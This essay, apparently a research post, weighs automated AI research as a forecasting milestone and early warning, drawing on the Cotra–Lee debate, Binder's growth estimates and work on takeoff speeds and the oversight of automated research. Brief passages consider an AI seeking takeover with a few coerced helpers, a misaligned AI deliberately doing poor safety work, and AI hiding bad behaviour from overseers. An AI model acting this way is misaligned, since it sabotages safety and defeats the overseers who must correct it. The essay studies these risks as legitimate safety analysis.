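Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, thinks ten years is far too soon for self-sufficient AI. In a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, he gave it less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never arrives.

Six years before the debate, Lee watched small delivery robots carry lunch around a university campus. They worked well and needed no major breakthrough, so he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still rare. Lee expects that once someone builds a humanoid robot with all the physical abilities of a person, it will take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million cheap, repairable ones.

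Cotra suspects that poor AI limits today's humanoid robots more than poor hardware does. If so, automated AI research would address the main problem directly, and better AI could control the thousands of robots that companies already make each year. Lee thinks the hardware is also far behind the human body. A human hand, for example, has a great many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object with exactly the right force.

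*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives some support to Cotra's side, with evidence that crude hardware can do skilled work if its controller is good enough. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

This is decent evidence about hands, but it doesn't answer Lee's other objection, that robots break down. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing labor that costs $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks. Lee worries about a robot that has to go back to the factory after one week. By then it would have replaced about $5,000 of labor, so if each repair cost that much, the robot would never pay for itself.

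Chip factories also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on these jobs, since demand for chips makes it profitable, and that more capable AI will be better at working out unfamiliar tasks from textbooks and trial and error. Automated AI research would probably do more to improve this general ability than to help train AI on the specific jobs, which requires access to the factories and their staff.

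AI might be able to run an industrial society before robots can replace everyone. Cotra and Lee discussed a world in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this could become technically possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, although he hopes people would refuse. He expects it would take tens of millions of people, because someone has to be on site when a machine gets stuck, for example at a mine in Chile. Cotra asked whether thousands might be enough. She guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, and she would like someone to track the number. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI trying to take over might need only a small group of willing or coerced helpers.

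If Lee is right, a company could automate its AI research decades before robots replace factory workers, so leaving out production makes the milestone a poor forecast of economic change. The omission matters much less when the milestone is used as an early warning. Cotra thinks AI could plausibly take over the world while still relying on people for physical work, and waiting for self-sufficient AI before taking precautions would mean acting too late.

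### Years of progress per year

Automated research would also leave most of science with slow experiments. To measure how much this matters, Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, asks how many years' worth of progress physical technologies such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI became able to do all the intellectual work in these fields in 2028. A year's worth of progress means the average annual progress over the past 20 years or so.

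| View | Progress after AI can do the intellectual work | What people would see beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Centuries' worth within months, weeks or even days | Little change in physical technology while AI improves its own software |
| Slow takeoff | An unrecognizable world within a few years | Robots and automated factories spreading |
| No takeoff | Slightly faster than before, or the old pace where progress would otherwise have stalled | Nothing unusual |

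Suppose a better battery takes a year of thinking and a year of charging and discharging test cells. If AI did the thinking instantly, each battery would take one year instead of two. The answer to Cotra's question would then be two. For the answer to be ten, AI would also have to cut the testing to about ten weeks, perhaps by predicting the results from shorter tests. Some delays in medicine, which is not among Cotra's examples, are harder to avoid. A trial that directly checks whether patients live five years longer takes at least five years.

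Cotra thinks this number explains much of the disagreement about AI risk. A country with a six-month lead in AI could probably impose its will on every other country if that lead became centuries in weapons technology, but the lead would hardly matter if it became only seven months.

A superhuman AI researcher may not even be able to do the thinking in these other sciences, let alone the experiments, so predicting when AI will reach the milestone doesn't predict when progress in batteries or medicine will speed up. This is a serious weakness in a forecast of economic change, but it may not be one in an early warning. On the fast view, laboratories and factories would look much the same until AI was already vastly superhuman, so people watching them would get almost no notice.

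### Would the skill carry over?

The AI Futures Model forecasts both when AI will automate AI research and when AI will match top experts at nearly every cognitive task. But the AI Futures Project calls the model's step from research skill to general skill "very rough", so the model's dates for general ability are less reliable than its dates for AI research.

The main reason to expect a quick step is that people give AI new skills through AI research. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Cotra suggested directing automated researchers to fill the gaps in what AI can do, for example by building a system that is good at moral philosophy or at defending against pandemics. In the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo argues that AI might automate its own research before it can keep learning on the job or learn from as little data as people do, and that the faster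 research would soon fix both weaknesses.

AI has improved fastest where it gets quick and reliable feedback, such as whether a program runs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports especially strong progress on large software tasks that are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that her friends in machine learning got much more help from AI than she did with her own work, which included deciding on grants. She also said that training AI to carry out a plan is much harder than training it to write one. A company can train AI to write proposals that people like, because a person can read and approve one within minutes. But each attempt at leading thousands of people and robots through a year of work takes a year to judge.

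An automated AI researcher could not shorten that year, but it might find a way to learn from fewer attempts. This should be possible, since people learn to run projects after seeing only a handful. No one knows how long the search would take, but Cotra's January forecasts on Planned Obsolescence imply that it could be quick. She gave a 5% chance that AI would surpass the top experts in every field by the end of 2026, mainly through the automation of AI research around the middle of the year. This was half the chance she gave to nearly full automation, so she evidently thought a gap of six months or less was quite possible.

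In the interview, Cotra also described an unlucky sequence in which AI becomes brilliant at AI research and nothing else. The host, Rob Wiblin, objected that such a system would not be very dangerous, because it couldn't take over or invent weapons. Cotra agreed that the danger would come later, but thought the narrow system might stumble on a training method that quickly produced a general one. People would then have had months of warning, but no AI that could help them prepare.

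An AI that reaches the milestone may lack general skill, so a forecaster can't tell from the milestone when AI will be able to do most jobs. The milestone is still useful as a warning, because general ability could follow within months, but the warning could also come years early.

### Ability without adoption

Even AI that could do most jobs would change the economy only when people used it. Epoch AI gives the example of GDPval, an OpenAI test of realistic tasks from a wide range of American jobs. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the test soon after its release, yet AI's effects on the economy remained "muted". This is partly because the test doesn't reflect everything in a real job, so slow adoption is not the only possible cause.

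People who agree about AI's abilities can still disagree about the consequences. Cotra told 80,000 Hours about a conference panel of ten people, mostly investors and technologists. About seven expected that by 2030 AI would be able to do everything humans can do. Eight expected AI to create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When she asked about the apparent contradiction, some switched to a much weaker definition of AGI.

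Wiblin said in the same interview that forecasts of AI's peak effect range from adding 0.3 percentage points to annual growth to making the economy grow by 1,000% a year. An economy growing at 2% a year doubles in 35 years. An extra 0.3 points would shorten that to about 30 years, and 1,000% growth would shorten it to three and a half months. People who expect little change point out that radio, television and computers never pushed growth in the richest countries much above 2%. Others expect a large effect, noting that growth has sped up before, from perhaps 0.1% a year in 3000 BC to that 2%.

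Binder uses records of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. If robots and AI did all the work, physical output could double about once a year without any new technology. Today people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, since there would be nobody to staff extra factories. An automated economy could build robots to staff them, so it could reinvest much more of its output.

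Even in Binder's calculation, the boom starts slowly, because there are few robots and few machines for making them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double, and total production would also take several years to double. Binder considers a few years of slow adoption negligible compared with the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive, which might be 2030 or 2050. But for someone who expects automated AI research in 2027, those few years could be most of the wait for the boom.

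Slow adoption is another reason not to use the milestone as an economic forecast. It hardly affects the milestone's use as an early warning, because an AI company can use its best model for research without selling it to anyone, so the danger could grow while the rest of the economy looked normal.

### The world could change first

AI could transform other industries before AI research is automated. It could change them as thoroughly as machines changed farming, even if every one of them still needed human workers.

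In his debate with Cotra, Lee said he expects much of the physical economy to develop this way, with specialized robots doing 95% to 99% of a job and a person carrying parts to them or fixing them when they break. Binder calculates that if people had to do only one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. He adds that whether AI can replace doctors or lawyers doesn't affect how fast an industrial economy can grow. By the same logic, whether AI can replace AI researchers might not matter either. AI that could run factories but had poor research taste could set off the boom while people continued to choose the experiments.

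On the slow-takeoff view, AI also improves itself in a strong feedback loop, but only once machines make the chips and power plants as well as the software. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. They describe a first phase in which AI directs human workers, before machines can build more machines without them. This phase might begin while AI companies still employ human researchers.

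Revenue is another possible sign. Leading AI companies had about $20 billion in annual revenue at the end of 2025, growing about 4.1-fold a year. The AI Futures Project calculates that if that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, which is most of what the world now produces in a year. The forecasters admit that this is a little silly, since every earlier technology boom leveled off, but the calculation doesn't depend on AI doing any AI research.

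In the reverse case, the changes would arrive before the milestone, so it would fail as both a warning and a forecast. So far, the evidence suggests that the milestone will come before the changes to physical industry. METR's November 2026 assessment estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, while Cotra, in the debate with Lee, described humanoid robots as not yet very useful. The order is less certain for office work, since AI can do it without robots and much of it may be easier than AI research.

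### Safety and the decisions left to people

A company that automates its research also has to decide what the research is for. If automation made work on new abilities ten times as fast but safety work only three times as fast, each year would bring ten years' worth of new abilities and three years' worth of safety work.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI may help less with safety research than with other AI research, because safety is harder to measure, especially if an AI hides its bad behavior, and AI has improved most at tasks with a clear score. OpenAI also found that its own model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse on coding tasks when they were framed as safety research. However, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that much of safety research closely resembles other machine learning research, and that her friends who work on it were already getting large speed-ups. Work on negotiation or the design of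 new policies may benefit much less.

The main AI companies all plan to use AI to make later AI safe. Cotra hopes they will move as much AI labor as possible from capabilities to safety once automated research begins, because by default there might be only about 12 months before AI becomes uncontrollably powerful. But Wiblin notes in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026) that no company has committed to a specific share. OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team a fixed share of compute, but Leike said the team had struggled to get what it needed. The AI doing this work would also have to be trustworthy. A system that wanted to escape human control would have a reason to do poor work on pandemic defenses as well as on alignment, since better defenses would make a takeover harder.

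People may keep making the largest decisions for some time. In the nearly full automation that Cotra describes on Planned Obsolescence, people still set research goals that would take a human team years, such as finding methods that learn from less data, and thousands of agents do the rest. But if a company needs far fewer researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to build something dangerous, with few colleagues able to object.

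Chan and colleagues call the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets the "oversight gap". Automation could widen this gap because agents produce more work to check and the remaining staff lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. It could also narrow the gap because agents leave extensive records and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that human employees would not accept. Cotra would like companies to report what share of their code changes were both mostly written and mostly reviewed by AI. A rising share would show that people were handing over the job of approving code as well as writing it.

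This affects how dangerous the period after the milestone would be and how well people could use the time, but it doesn't make automated AI research a worse early warning or economic forecast. Governments and workers won't adapt ten times as fast just because AI research speeds up tenfold, and some preparations have to start before the warning comes. Cotra's example is a stockpile of vaccines and protective equipment, which takes a long time to build even with excellent AI advice.
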